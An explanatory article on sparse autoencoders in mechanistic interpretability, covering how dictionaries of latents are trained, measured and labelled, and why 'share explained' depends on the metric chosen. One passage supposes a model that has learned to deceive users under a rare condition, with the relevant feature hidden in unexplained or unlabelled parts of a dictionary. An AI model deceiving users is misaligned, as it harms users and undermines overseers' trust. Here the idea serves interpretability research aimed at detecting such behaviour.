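# How Much of a Neural Network's Computation Can Be Explained by Features Humans Can Name

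## What a sparse dictionary is and what it is meant to explain

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that examines the numbers inside a trained neural network to try to work out how it computes its outputs. One of its main tools is the sparse dictionary, a long list of directions learned from the activity in one part of the network. At any given word, a handful of these directions add up to roughly what that part of the network holds in memory. Researchers then try to write a short description of each direction, such as "Korean text" or "the word *stop* after a negation". If every direction had a true description and the directions added up exactly, the descriptions would be a readable account of that part of the network. In practice, some directions are hard to describe and the sums are only approximate, so researchers have had to find ways to measure how much of the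 computation the descriptions cover.

### Activation vectors and the residual stream

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts its input text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a list of numbers, the activation vector, which has hundreds of entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. The vector then passes through a stack of layers, and each layer adds something to it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the step as

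$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \text{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \text{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

where $h_\ell$ is the vector after layer $\ell$, and $h'_\ell$ is the vector once the attention part of that layer has added its share. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running total the residual stream. At any depth it equals the token's starting vector plus everything that the layers so far have added.

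Attention heads move information from one token's vector to another's, so the vector for "stop" can carry the information that "don't" came before it. The multilayer perceptron (MLP) processes each token separately. It multiplies the token's vector by a matrix to get a longer list of numbers, called neurons, applies a nonlinear function to each neuron, and multiplies the result by a second matrix to return it to the size of the residual stream. Researchers can collect activation vectors from the residual stream, the attention output or the MLP output, and a standard dictionary describes only the site it learned from.

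An MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions. Elhage and colleagues therefore calculate that, by layer 25 of a 50-layer model, 100 times as many neurons have written into the stream as it has dimensions.

### Why single neurons make poor units

Describing a language model by listing what each neuron responds to mostly fails. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a neuron in a small model that responded to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. The problem is worse in the residual stream. One could rotate the whole space, adjust the matrices that touch it to match, and get a model that behaves identically, so there is no reason to expect any single coordinate to mean anything.

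The leading explanation is superposition. A feature is a variable that the network itself represents and uses. A network in superposition represents more features than it has dimensions by giving each feature its own direction and letting the directions overlap slightly. An $n$-dimensional space can have at most $n$ mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of *almost* perpendicular ones grows exponentially with $n$.

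In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) deliberately produced superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions. They trained tiny networks to compress five features into two dimensions and then recover them. When all the features were active most of the time, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80 percent of the time, the network stored four features as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90 percent, it stored all five as the corners of a pentagon.

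The pentagon shows why this scheme works only when features are seldom active together. Its neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart. If one feature is active at strength 1, the vector's component is 1 along that feature's direction, 0.31 along the two neighbouring directions, and −0.81 along the other two. Subtracting 0.31 from every component and setting negative results to zero leaves only the active feature. If two features that are not neighbours are both active at strength 1, they partly cancel, so the component along each is only 0.19, while the component along the inactive feature between them is 0.62. The same subtraction then removes both active features and leaves only the inactive one.

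The number of features a network stores depends on the data and on the width of the model. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) analyses a version of this toy model in which a network can store all the features, or overlap some of them and leave out the rest. Nobody knows how many features a real language model stores, so the length of a complete dictionary is also unknown.

Superposition in large models also remains a hypothesis. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Huben, Cunningham and colleagues, 2024) describes it as one hypothesised cause of polysemantic neurons. Bricken and colleagues give another, using the example of a single on-off neuron and four mutually exclusive features, each of which calls for a different next token. If the neuron fires for one feature only, the average prediction loss is $\frac{3}{4}\ln 3 \approx 0.82$. If it fires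 for two, the loss is $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. Training therefore favours a neuron that fires for two features, even without superposition. Barez and colleagues add that dictionary methods can find interpretable entries in networks that have no superposition, so finding such entries does not confirm the superposition hypothesis.

### The sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network trained to rebuild activation vectors from a few active entries, called latents, of a large dictionary. Many papers also call these entries features, which blurs the useful distinction between a latent, which is a product of training the SAE, and a feature, which is a claim about the network under study.

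In the baseline form that Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, set out, the SAE has two halves. The encoder turns an activation vector $x$ into a list $z$ of latent activations, and the decoder turns $z$ back into an approximation $\hat{x}$:

$$z = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{pre}}$$

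ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction of one latent, and the $b$ terms are learned offsets. Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda\|z\|_1$$

The first term penalizes reconstruction error. The second penalizes the sum of the latent activations, which pushes most of them to zero, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of this penalty. Penalizing the *number* of active latents would be more natural, but that number changes in jumps and gives gradient descent no slope to follow. Penalizing the sum, however, lowers the activation of every latent, including those that are plainly present. Researchers usually hold each decoder column at length 1, since training could otherwise reduce the penalty by shrinking the activations and lengthening the columns to compensate.

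Two later designs drop the penalty on size. TopK keeps the $k$ largest entries of $z$ and sets the rest to zero. JumpReLU keeps an entry only if it exceeds a threshold learned separately for each latent.

Dictionaries can be large. Bricken and colleagues decomposed a layer of 512 neurons using dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents, and Gao and colleagues trained a dictionary of 16 million latents on GPT-4.

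### One token, worked through

Suppose the site has four dimensions and the dictionary has six latents, with numbers invented to keep the arithmetic short. The vector for the token "stop" is $x = (3, 1, 1, 1.5)$ and the offset is $b_{\text{pre}} = (1, 0, 0, 1)$, so the encoder works on the difference, $(2, 1, 1, 0.5)$. Suppose also that it scores each latent by the dot product of this difference with the latent's own direction, and that the activation function is TopK with $k = 2$.

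| Latent | Direction | Score | Activation after TopK |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.6, 0.8, 0, 0) | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 2 | (0, 0, 0.8, 0.6) | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 3 | (0.8, −0.6, 0, 0) | 1.0 | 0 |
| 4 | (0.5, −0.5, 0.5, −0.5) | 0.75 | 0 |
| 5 | (0, 0, 0.6, −0.8) | 0.2 | 0 |
| 6 | (0, 0.6, −0.8, 0) | −0.2 | 0 |

Latents 1 and 2 fire. The decoder adds the offset, 2.0 times the first direction and 1.1 times the second, which gives $\hat{x} = (2.2, 1.6, 0.88, 1.66)$. The reconstruction error is $x - \hat{x} = (0.8, -0.6, 0.12, -0.16)$.

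The error in this example is 1.0 times the direction of latent 3 plus 0.2 times the direction of latent 5. The dictionary had suitable entries, but the limit of two active latents switched them off. With $k = 3$, nearly all of the error would disappear. Errors in real dictionaries are much harder to account for. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) adopts the term "dark matter" for the activity that a dictionary fails to explain.

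Three quantities describe how a dictionary performs over many tokens. The first, L0, is the average number of latents active on a token. A TopK dictionary fixes the number of active latents at $k$ for every token, while a JumpReLU dictionary lets it vary. For example, a JumpReLU dictionary with every threshold at 1.05 would pick the same two latents for "stop" and might pick five for the next word.

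The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) compares the size of the error with the error one would make by always guessing the average activation $\bar{x}$:

$$\text{FVU} = \frac{\sum \|x - \hat{x}\|^2}{\sum \|x - \bar{x}\|^2}$$

Perfect reconstruction gives 0, and guessing the average gives 1. If the average in the example happens to equal the offset, the squared error is 1.04 and the squared distance from the average is 6.25, so this token contributes an unexplained share of about 17 percent. At $k = 3$ the share would be 0.6 percent. FVU therefore means little without the L0 beside it. Even the two together can mislead: Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide dictionary could rebuild every vector perfectly with one active latent each, simply by having an entry for every possible vector, and that such a dictionary would be "completely structure-less and uninteresting". (A related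 measure, loss recovered, looks at how well the model still predicts text when the reconstruction stands in for the real vector.)

The third quantity is dead latents, the dictionary entries that have stopped firing. Gao and colleagues count a latent as dead if it hasn't fired for 10 million tokens. In their runs without countermeasures, up to 90 percent of latents died. They cut this to 7 percent in their 16-million-latent dictionary by initializing the encoder as the transpose of the decoder and training dead latents to model the reconstruction error. An earlier dictionary from another team had 34 million latents, of which only 12 million were alive. If researchers could label 6 million latents in that dictionary, they could report a labelled share of 50 percent by counting only live latents, or 18 percent by counting all of them.

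An SAE describes what a vector contains at one site but not how the network computed it. To study the computation, researchers use a transcoder, which has the same encoder-decoder structure but learns to produce an MLP layer's output from that layer's input. Its latents stand in for the layer's computation, so researchers can trace how an active latent in one layer contributes to a latent in a later layer. Like an SAE, a transcoder leaves an error, which is the difference between the layer's real output and the transcoder's output.

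### From latent to label

A latent is at first identified only by its row number. To label it, researchers run a large body of text through the model, collect the passages on which the latent fires most strongly, and look for what they share. When there are millions of latents, a language model reads the passages and proposes the labels. If latent 1 in the example fired at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", a fair label would be "the word *stop* after a negation".

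A label can easily be too broad. Gao and colleagues describe a case from earlier work by Bills and colleagues in which an explanation that covered every instance of "stop" still earned a high score. The label caught all the places where the unit fired, and the score did not penalize it for the many places where it wrongly predicted firing. Reading only the strongest examples can also mislead. In the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues, a neuron's highest activations nearly all came from one feature, while its weaker ones were far more mixed. A latent could have the same problem.

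For a dictionary to be useful in interpreting a network, Bricken and colleagues want it to meet three conditions: we can describe when each latent fires, we can describe what changes downstream when its value changes and this fits the first description, and the latents together explain a significant portion of what the layer does. Most labels are based only on the first condition.

### Why the unnamed remainder matters

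The goal is to read a network the way a programmer reads source code recovered from a compiled file. Engels and colleagues describe this as understanding networks from the bottom up, by breaking them into programs and the variables that those programs operate on. Labelled latents are candidates for the variables, which researchers need to find before they can identify the operations that connect them.

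An incomplete list of features is enough for many purposes. Someone who wants to know whether a model represents the language of a text needs only one good latent. But showing that a feature or circuit is absent requires a complete list. Behavioural tests can show that a model has some capability but can't show that it lacks one, which Barez and colleagues give as one of the reasons for looking inside. Elhage and colleagues hoped that a complete list of features would let researchers say that certain kinds of circuit do not exist in a model, and would catch dangers that nobody had thought to test for. If a model had learned to deceive its users under some rare condition, the variable that tracks the condition could be in the reconstruction error, in a latent that nobody managed to label, or in one whose label is slightly too broad.

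The remainder could also contain variables that have no human name. Elhage and colleagues declined to define features as things people understand, because a protein-folding network might discover a chemical structure that people do not yet recognise. Alternatively, much of the remainder may not be a variable of any kind. Gao and colleagues suggest that unstructured noise in the activations might explain why reconstruction seems to stop improving beyond some dictionary size. If so, ignoring the noise would lose nothing.

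We can't use the size of the remainder to decide between these readings, because FVU is an average over tokens. Elhage and colleagues guess that people with only a modest public presence, such as some of their co-authors, come up in fewer than one in a million tokens, yet language models have learned about them. If a dictionary completely missed such a feature, FVU would rise by about one part in a million, even if the feature made up all of the variance on its token. A latent that captured something rarer still, and fired once in 50 million tokens, would usually count as dead under the 10-million-token test.

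## Five ways to count the share explained

A labelled dictionary explains some percentage of a network, but Bricken and colleagues call the size of that percentage the question they are least able to answer, partly because people can mean different things by it. They might want to know how much of a layer's contribution to the model's predictions has an interpretation, or what fraction of the network's true features the dictionary has found. Nobody can compute that fraction, because nobody knows how many true features there are. Researchers could still compute at least five percentages, and the same dictionary can score 90 percent on one and 10 percent on another.

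This invented example uses a dictionary of 1,000 latents, 900 of which researchers have labelled. On an average token, 20 latents are active, 14 of them labelled. The labelled latents account for 45 percent of the variance of the activations, the unlabelled ones for 35 percent, and the reconstruction error for the other 20 percent. The model's prediction loss is the average of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. The loss is 3.0 when the model runs unmodified, 3.9 when it runs on the labelled latents alone, and 4.8 when the activations of those latents are also predicted from their labels instead of computed by the encoder. Replacing the whole activation vector with zeros (zero ablation) gives a loss of 8.0, and replacing it with its average over many texts (mean ablation) gives 5.0.

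| Measure | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Share of latents labelled | 900 / 1,000 | 90% |
| Share of active latents labelled, average token | 14 / 20 | 70% |
| Share of variance carried by labelled latents | 45 / 100 | 45% |
| Loss recovered, labelled latents only | 4.1 / 5.0 (zero) or 1.1 / 2.0 (mean) | 82% or 55% |
| Loss recovered, activations computed from labels | 3.2 / 5.0 (zero) or 0.2 / 2.0 (mean) | 64% or 10% |

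### Counting latents and weighing them

The share of latents labelled counts every latent equally. The share of active latents labelled weights each latent by how often it fires, because the firing rates of all the latents add up to L0. In the example, the 900 labelled latents account for 14 activations per token, so each fires on about 1.6 percent of tokens on average. The 100 unlabelled latents account for 6, so each fires on 6 percent on average. The share falls from 90 percent to 70 percent because the unlabelled latents fire nearly four times as often as the labelled ones. If the unlabelled latents fired less often than the labelled ones, the second share would be higher than the first.

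The plain count also depends on how finely the dictionary splits features. Bricken and colleagues found over a hundred latents in one dictionary that respond mainly to the token "the" in different contexts. Suppose a larger version of the invented dictionary replaced ten of its labelled latents with a hundred narrower ones each, all easy to label, and no two from the same hundred were ever active together. The share of latents labelled would rise from 90 to 95 percent, but the share of active latents labelled would stay at 70 percent, and we would understand the model no better.

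Neither count considers how strongly a latent fires. For that, split the activation vector's deviation from its average into a labelled part $a$, an unlabelled part $b$ and the error $e$, each also measured from its own average:

$$x - \bar{x} = a + b + e, \qquad \text{labelled share of variance} = \frac{\sum \|a\|^2}{\sum \|x - \bar{x}\|^2}$$

The invented dictionary has an FVU of 0.20, so it explains 80 percent of the variance, but 35 of those 80 percentage points come from latents without a label.

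These shares add up to 100 percent only if the three parts are orthogonal, as the example assumes. In practice the parts overlap, and a dictionary with more latents than dimensions can't have all its directions perpendicular. If $a$ and $b$ both have length 1 and the angle between them is 60 degrees, their sum has squared length 3. Each part accounts for a third of that, and the remaining third comes from their overlap. At 120 degrees the sum has squared length 1, the same as each part, so the two shares are 100 percent each and add up to 200 percent.

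Cancellation of this kind can greatly change a count. Oskin (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass*, added up what individual neurons and attention channels contribute to a model's score for the token it predicts. Some contributions raise the score and others lower it, and across eighteen models the opposing ones came to a median of seven times the net. A single prediction rested on between 3,000 and 200,000 components when Oskin divided by the total of the absolute values, but only on dozens when he divided by the net. He argues for the net because he considers the opposing contributions to be the network's housekeeping and not part of the answer, and the small count is justified only if he is right about that.

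Another problem with variance is that some latents help to rebuild the vector but hardly affect the model's output, and a labelled share of variance still counts them in full. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) describe the activations of such latents as effectively free parameters in the explanation.

### Loss recovered, and the baseline under it

To measure what matters to the network, researchers put the explained part in place of the real activations and look at how well the model still predicts text:

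$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{ablated}} - L_{\text{replaced}}}{L_{\text{ablated}} - L_{\text{original}}}$$

A score of 1 means that the replacement does no harm, and 0 means that it is no better than removing the activations. Researchers often compute published scores with every latent, labelled or not, as Bricken and colleagues did when they reported 79 percent for a dictionary of 4,096 latents. Keeping only the labelled latents is a harsher test. In the example, it gives $(8.0 - 3.9)/(8.0 - 3.0)$, or 82 percent, against zero ablation, and $(5.0 - 3.9)/(5.0 - 3.0)$, or 55 percent, against mean ablation. The harm to the model is 0.9 in both cases, and the scores differ only because the ablation baselines differ.

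Zero ablation of the residual stream is a very generous baseline because it erases everything the earlier layers have written, leaving a model so bad that almost any replacement looks good beside it. Gao and colleagues object to it for this reason and prefer to express the loss as an equivalent amount of training compute. In a discussion on *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, an online thread of short posts, one participant imagines a loss of 2 for the original model, 3 with the dictionary in place and 13 under zero ablation. The dictionary then recovers 91 percent of the loss, even though the increase from 2 to 3 means that the probability the model gives to the correct token has fallen, on geometric average, by a factor of 2.7.

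The meaning of a score also depends on where it is measured. Zeroing the output of one MLP layer removes only what that layer adds and leaves the rest of the residual stream in place, so a 90 percent score there corresponds to a quite different amount of damage than a 90 percent score in the residual stream.

Setting a component to zero may also give the network a value it has never produced. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) distinguishes two ways that replacing a component's value can do harm. The replacement deletes the information the component carried about the current input, and it can also feed later layers wrong or incoherent information, which the paper calls spoofing. Only the harm from deletion measures how much the component was contributing. In one of the paper's test prompts, Mary and John go to a store, Mary hands over an apple, and the text stops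 just before the recipient's name. GPT-2 small correctly fills in "John". If a researcher replaces a component's value with its value from a different prompt, a method called resample ablation, the component loses the information about Mary and John and may also gain information about two unrelated people.

To fix this, Li and Janson replace the value with the constant that gives the lowest loss. They prove that no replacement that ignores the input can do less harm, because a random replacement produces the average of the losses that its possible values would each produce as constants, and an average can't be lower than its smallest member. On prompts like the one about Mary and John, optimal ablation of the median attention head or MLP block did 11.1 percent as much damage as zero ablation and 33.0 percent as much as mean ablation. By their measure, most of the importance that the usual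 baselines assign to a component is spoofing.

A baseline this strict would give the invented dictionary low scores. If the best constant gives a loss of 4.6, the labelled latents recover 44 percent, and the activations computed from labels recover $(4.6 - 4.8)/(4.6 - 3.0)$, or −12.5 percent. Using one fixed vector for every token would therefore give a lower loss than computing the activations from the 900 labels.

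The choice of ablation also affects the numerator, because dropping the unlabelled latents is itself an ablation. Setting them to zero will give a different loss from holding each at its average activation, and either result can be reported as "labelled latents only".

### Having a label and having an accurate one

The four measures down to "labelled latents only" treat a label as something a latent either has or lacks, so their results depend on the test for having one. Gao and colleagues automatically generated explanations in the form of short token patterns with wildcards. For one latent, the pattern had a precision of 0.97 (nearly every time it predicted firing, the latent fired) and a recall of 0.56 (it caught just over half of the real firings). For another, the figures were 0.06 and 0.05. A count without a threshold would include both latents, because each has an explanation.

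Computing the activations from the labels makes every inaccuracy count against the share explained. A person or model reads the label and the text, predicts how strongly the latent fires, and passes the prediction to the decoder. Bricken and colleagues suggested this in 2023 and estimated that the naive version would cost \$12,500 to \$25,000 for a single text of 4,096 tokens and 100,000 latents, because it would query a large language model once for every latent at every token.

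Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language*, kept the computation manageable by using a small model, one layer and one token per text. They trained a transcoder with 32,768 latents, 32 of them active at a time, on the sixth MLP layer of Pythia 160M. They then gave Llama 3 8B each latent's explanation along with the text, and it rated from 0 to 10 how strongly the latent should fire. This took 327 million predictions over 10,000 texts. The raw ratings were far too high, so they rescaled each latent's ratings to match the distribution of its true activations. Even after rescaling, the model's loss was close to what it would have been without the layer's output.

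The main reason Paulo and Belrose give is that false alarms far outnumber the latents that are really active. Specificity is the share of a latent's silent tokens on which its label correctly predicts silence. About 32,700 latents are silent on any token, so even labels with 99 percent specificity would produce about 330 false alarms, against 32 latents that are really active. The labels they tested averaged around 80 percent, or some 6,500 false alarms per token. The rescaling removed many of these by pushing weak predictions to zero, but it also silenced latents that the labels had correctly predicted to be active.

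Labels of the same quality produce more false alarms as the dictionary grows. At 99 percent specificity, the invented dictionary would have about 10 false alarms alongside its 20 active latents, and a dictionary of 16 million latents would have about 160,000. A poor score can also result from the model doing the predicting, since a stronger model might predict better from the same labels.

In the invented example, leaving out the unlabelled latents and the error raises the loss from 3.0 to 3.9, and replacing the encoder with labels raises it further to 4.8. Half of the increase comes from the parts that have no label, and half from labels that are not good enough to replace the encoder. The 90 percent at the top of the table does not reflect the second half.

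### Explaining a vector and explaining how the network made it

Even an SAE that scored 100 on all five measures would not show how the network computed the vector the SAE describes. Ayonrinde and Jaburi therefore treat SAEs as explanations of representations, and look to circuits, the connected components that carry out a behaviour, to explain mechanisms. They wonder whether cataloguing all of a model's features is much different from naming every beetle in an ecosystem without learning how the beetles evolved or interact.

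Paulo and Belrose ran their test on both their transcoder and an SAE in the residual stream of the same layer, and the results were similar. The SAE test measures how well the labels predict what is in the stream after all the layers so far, while the transcoder test measures how well they predict what one MLP layer adds to it.

Their transcoder also contains a matrix that maps the input directly to the output, bypassing the latents. The matrix improves the approximation without lowering the latents' interpretability scores. But it has no latents to label, so both the numerator and the denominator of a labelled share omit whatever part of the layer's computation runs through it.

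### Description length

There is another way to judge a dictionary, which is to ask how short a description it gives. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, imagine sending a model's activations to a friend. The sender transmits the decoder once and then, for each token, which latents are active and how strongly. The description length is the number of bits this takes, and the best dictionary is the one with the shortest description among those that keep the error below a fixed tolerance. Once there are many tokens, the one-off cost of the decoder hardly matters, and an upper bound on the cost per token is roughly

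$$L_0\,(B + \log_2 D)$$

where $D$ is the number of latents and $B$ the number of bits for one activation value. Naming one latent out of $D$ takes $\log_2 D$ bits.

The paper's example is an SAE for GPT-2 with 25,000 latents, 65 of them active, and 7 bits per value. It needs $65 \times (7 + 14.6)$, or 1,405 bits per token. Sending the 768 raw numbers needs $768 \times 7 = 5{,}376$ bits, though the raw numbers are exact and the SAE's reconstruction captures 93 percent of the variance. The paper also considers a dictionary with a separate latent for every possible text of 128 tokens. It reports 13,993 bits for this dictionary, but that figure multiplies $B$ by $\log_2 D$, whereas the formula adds them and gives about 2,006. The ordinary SAE still needs fewer bits, but the gap is much smaller, and the giant dictionary's decoder would be far too large to leave out of the count.

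Sparsity alone isn't enough to decide whether a combination of properties should have its own latent. Suppose two properties of text, A and B, are each present on 10 percent of tokens. A dictionary can have one latent for each, or it can have three that never fire together, for A alone, B alone, and both. The three-latent version always has the lower L0. But if A and B are independent, it needs 0.95 bits per token to encode which latents fire, and the two-latent version needs 0.94. If A and B occur together on 8 percent of tokens, the three-latent version needs only 0.69 bits, which justifies a separate latent for the combination. Choosing the dictionary that needs fewer bits could limit the splitting that inflates the share of latents labelled.

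However, description length does not measure the share explained. Ayonrinde and colleagues treat the activations and directions themselves as the explanation and leave putting them into words for a later step. The invented dictionary takes about 339 bits per token whether researchers have labelled 900 of its latents or none.

It is also unclear whether shorter descriptions are easier to understand. When Ayonrinde and colleagues trained dictionaries on images of handwritten digits, all with the same error, the one with the shortest description had latents that looked like pen strokes. Wider and sparser dictionaries had latents that looked like whole digits, and denser ones had latents that looked like small fragments. Bricken and colleagues had earlier tried using total information as a guide for language models, but gave it up because it did not generally track how interpretable the latents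 seemed to them. Some dictionaries that scored well on it had hundreds of latents active per token. The two findings don't contradict each other, because Bricken and colleagues compared dictionaries with different amounts of error, which the fixed tolerance rules out. But the evidence that shorter descriptions are easier to understand comes from images of ten digits, and the latents were judged by eye.

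## How many latents human raters can label

The most direct way to test a label is to show people passages where a latent fires and ask whether they can see the pattern. Researchers have done this since 2023, but they asked raters different questions about different kinds of latents, so the results can't be combined into one percentage. In the clearest recent test, on a small model, people recognised the pattern reliably for about a third of the latents and did little better than guessing for about a seventh.

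### Strong and weak activations

The evidence listed in the summary of *Towards Monosemanticity* includes a human analysis of a large random sample of latents, close studies of a few, and automated analyses of all of them. The close studies show why a rater's verdict depends so much on which passages they see.

One of the 4,096 latents in the main dictionary responds to Arabic script. Bricken and colleagues wrote a formula that estimates how likely a string is to be Arabic script and compared it with the latent's activations. Arabic script makes up 0.13 percent of the training tokens but 81 percent of the tokens on which this latent fires. That share is only 25 percent when the latent is barely active and 98 percent when its activation is above 5. A rater who saw only the strongest examples would write "Arabic script" without hesitation, but one who saw a random sample of the active tokens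 would find that about one in five was something else, and could reasonably answer "maybe".

The neurons in the same layer did much worse. Only one of the 512 had any Arabic script among its 20 strongest examples, and it had just one, alongside 18 in English and one in Cyrillic. The neuron whose activity best tracked the latent's responded to a mixture of non-English languages. This is good evidence that a latent can isolate something that no single neuron does, but Bricken and colleagues say they chose these latents because they were easy to analyse, so we can't infer from this example how often this happens.

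Bricken and colleagues argue that interpreting strong activations correctly matters most because they have the largest effect on the model's predictions. They also suggest that a latent may behave inconsistently at low activation because its direction differs slightly from that of the real feature. In that case the label would describe the feature correctly, but the latent would detect it slightly inaccurately.

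Even a rater shown the full range of activations sees only passages on which the latent fires, and so can't notice where it fails to fire. The Arabic latent did not fire on five examples of the prefix "al-", the Arabic definite article, where a different latent fired instead. *C2R* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem, known as feature absorption, with a latent for words that start with S. It might not fire on "short" and "small" because narrower latents fire on them instead. A rater would label it "starts with S" and answer "yes", although the true description is "starts with S, with some exceptions".

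### Blinded comparisons of dictionary designs

Two 2024 studies used human raters to test whether newer dictionary designs have latents that are easier to understand. A Gated SAE uses one encoder step to decide which latents are active and another to compute how strongly, which avoids the lowered activations of a baseline SAE. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, 2024) compared the two designs on two openly available language models. Five raters judged 150 latents from Pythia-2.8B, and seven judged 192 from Gemma-7B.

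The raters saw the latents in random order and did not know which design, site or layer each one came from, except that they rated Gemma's attention latents separately because of a debugging problem. For each latent, they decided whether some explanation fitted its behaviour, "in particular for its highest activating examples", wrote the explanation down, and answered "yes", "maybe" or "no". The researchers scored these answers 2, 1 and 0 and paired each Gated latent with a baseline latent from the same model, site, layer and rater. The Gated latents scored 0.13 points higher on average (90 percent confidence interval 0 to 0.26), and the researchers concluded that they are at least comparable to baseline latents.

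*Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum et al., 2024) used a similar procedure to compare JumpReLU, TopK and Gated dictionaries on Gemma 2 9B. It tested 81 dictionaries, one for each combination of the three designs, three sites, three layers and three levels of sparsity (about 20, 75 and 150 active latents per token). Five raters each judged one latent from every dictionary, giving 405 ratings. This time the raters saw passages from the full range of activations and judged whether the latent was mostly monosemantic, meaning that it responds to one thing. The three designs received similar ratings.

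The finding that the designs are "similar" is imprecise because each received only 135 ratings. If 70 percent of those ratings were "yes", the 95 percent margin of error would be about 8 points either way, and a real difference of 5 points between two designs would probably go undetected.

The two studies also didn't ask raters to compare the weak activations of baseline SAEs with those of newer designs, where a difference seems most likely. Baseline SAEs have no separate threshold for deciding whether a latent is active, and the Gated study speculates that this is why their weak activations are so noisy. That study included baseline SAEs, but its raters concentrated on the strongest examples. The raters in *Jumping Ahead* saw weak examples too, but all three designs they judged have a threshold.

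### What to do with "maybe"

Two dictionaries with the same average rating can have different shares of labelled latents, and which share is larger can depend on whether "maybe" counts as labelled. Suppose raters score each latent 2 for "yes", 1 for "maybe" and 0 for "no". A dictionary with 60 "yes", 25 "maybe" and 15 "no" out of 100 latents has an average of 1.45. Its labelled share is 60 percent if only "yes" counts and 85 percent if "maybe" counts too. Another dictionary, with 50 "yes", 45 "maybe" and 5 "no", has the same average, but its shares are 50 and 95 percent.

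The 0.13-point advantage of the Gated latents is similarly ambiguous. It could come from 13 in every 100 latents moving from "no" to "maybe", which would leave the strict share unchanged, or from "maybe" to "yes", which would raise it by 13 percentage points.

### Dead, rare and very common latents

Dead latents can change the count far more than the choice of rubric. For Gemma-7B, Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues report that 98.7 percent of latents were alive in a Gated dictionary for the residual stream at layer 20, but only 3.5 percent were alive in one for the MLP output at layer 27. Each dictionary had 131,072 latents. If raters could label 80 percent of the live latents in each, they could label 79 percent of all latents in the first dictionary and 3 percent in the second.

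Latents that fire only rarely are harder to handle. Bricken and colleagues call one group of them "ultralow density" latents, and excluded the group when they mapped how the latents of a small dictionary split into narrower ones in a larger dictionary. Excluding such a group from a rating study would raise the labelled share if its members are hard to label. Including it would leave raters with little evidence for each latent. In a sample of 10 million tokens, a latent that fires once in 5 million will provide about two passages, and raters can find something in common between almost any two passages.

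Random sampling has the opposite weakness with latents that fire very often, because they are so few that it rarely picks them. In the dictionaries that *Jumping Ahead* describes, fewer than 0.06 percent of latents are active on more than 10 percent of tokens, or at most 78 of 131,072. A random sample of 135 latents would have less than a 10 percent chance of including any of them. Yet 70 such latents would account for at least 7 of the latents active on an average token. The ratings therefore provide almost no evidence about whether people could label these latents, even though they could make up a substantial share of active latents.

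### Recognising a pattern without naming it

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, assess latents without labeling them. They count a latent as interpretable if a person can intuitively understand it well enough to tell passages where it fires from passages where it doesn't, and they question the assumption that its meaning must fit into a few words.

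In their test, the rater sees five short passages with some tokens highlighted and has to pick the odd one out. Four of the passages activate the latent at a similar strength, because they all come from the same tenth of its activation distribution. The fifth doesn't activate it, and comes from the passages that activate other latents. A rater who guessed would be right 20 percent of the time.

The authors did the test themselves on 56 latents from SmolLM2, a language model with 135 million parameters, usually with 10 to 20 sets of passages per latent. They mixed up the latents to make it harder to apply what they had learned from one set to the next, and they did not see which tenth the passages came from. They picked the odd one out 65 percent of the time on average, and 78 percent when the passages came from the strongest activations. About a third of the latents scored above 80 percent,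 and one in seven scored below 30 percent.

If we assume that a rater either sees the pattern and answers correctly or sees nothing and guesses, 65 percent accuracy means that raters see the pattern in about 56 percent of the sets. For the strongest activations, they see it in about 73 percent.

The one-in-seven figure may be too low, because each latent's score is based on so few answers. A rater who was only guessing would score 30 percent or more about a third of the time on ten sets and about a fifth of the time on twenty. Some latents that made no sense to the raters could therefore have ended up in the middle group.

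Passing the test can also be easier than writing an accurate label. Some of the latents that Bricken and colleagues found fire on "the" in mathematical text. A rater could spot the intruder for such a latent because its highlighted word isn't "the", without noticing that the other four passages are about mathematics. A rater could also sense that four passages belong together without being able to say why, and that latent would pass the test but have no label. The test doesn't measure how common either case is.

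Drawing four passages from each tenth of the distribution also leaves out the rarest latents. It requires at least 40 passages per latent, and a latent that fires once in a million tokens would need about 40 million tokens of text to produce that many.

### How far raters agree

Most evaluations now use language models as raters. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024, reissued in 2026), in which Templeton and colleagues trained dictionaries on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, is an example. According to Paulo and Belrose, a model rates how relevant a proposed interpretation is to a passage and the activations in it under the paper's rubric. These ratings can substitute for human ones only if models agree with people and people agree with each other.

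The two 2024 studies provide little evidence on the second question. In the Gated study, each latent had only one rater, so the researchers could not check whether two people would give the same latent the same rating, only whether some raters gave higher ratings than others overall. They found weak signs of this and concluded that labelling still has "a significant subjective component", though part of the difference may come from the raters having seen different mixes of latents from the two models.

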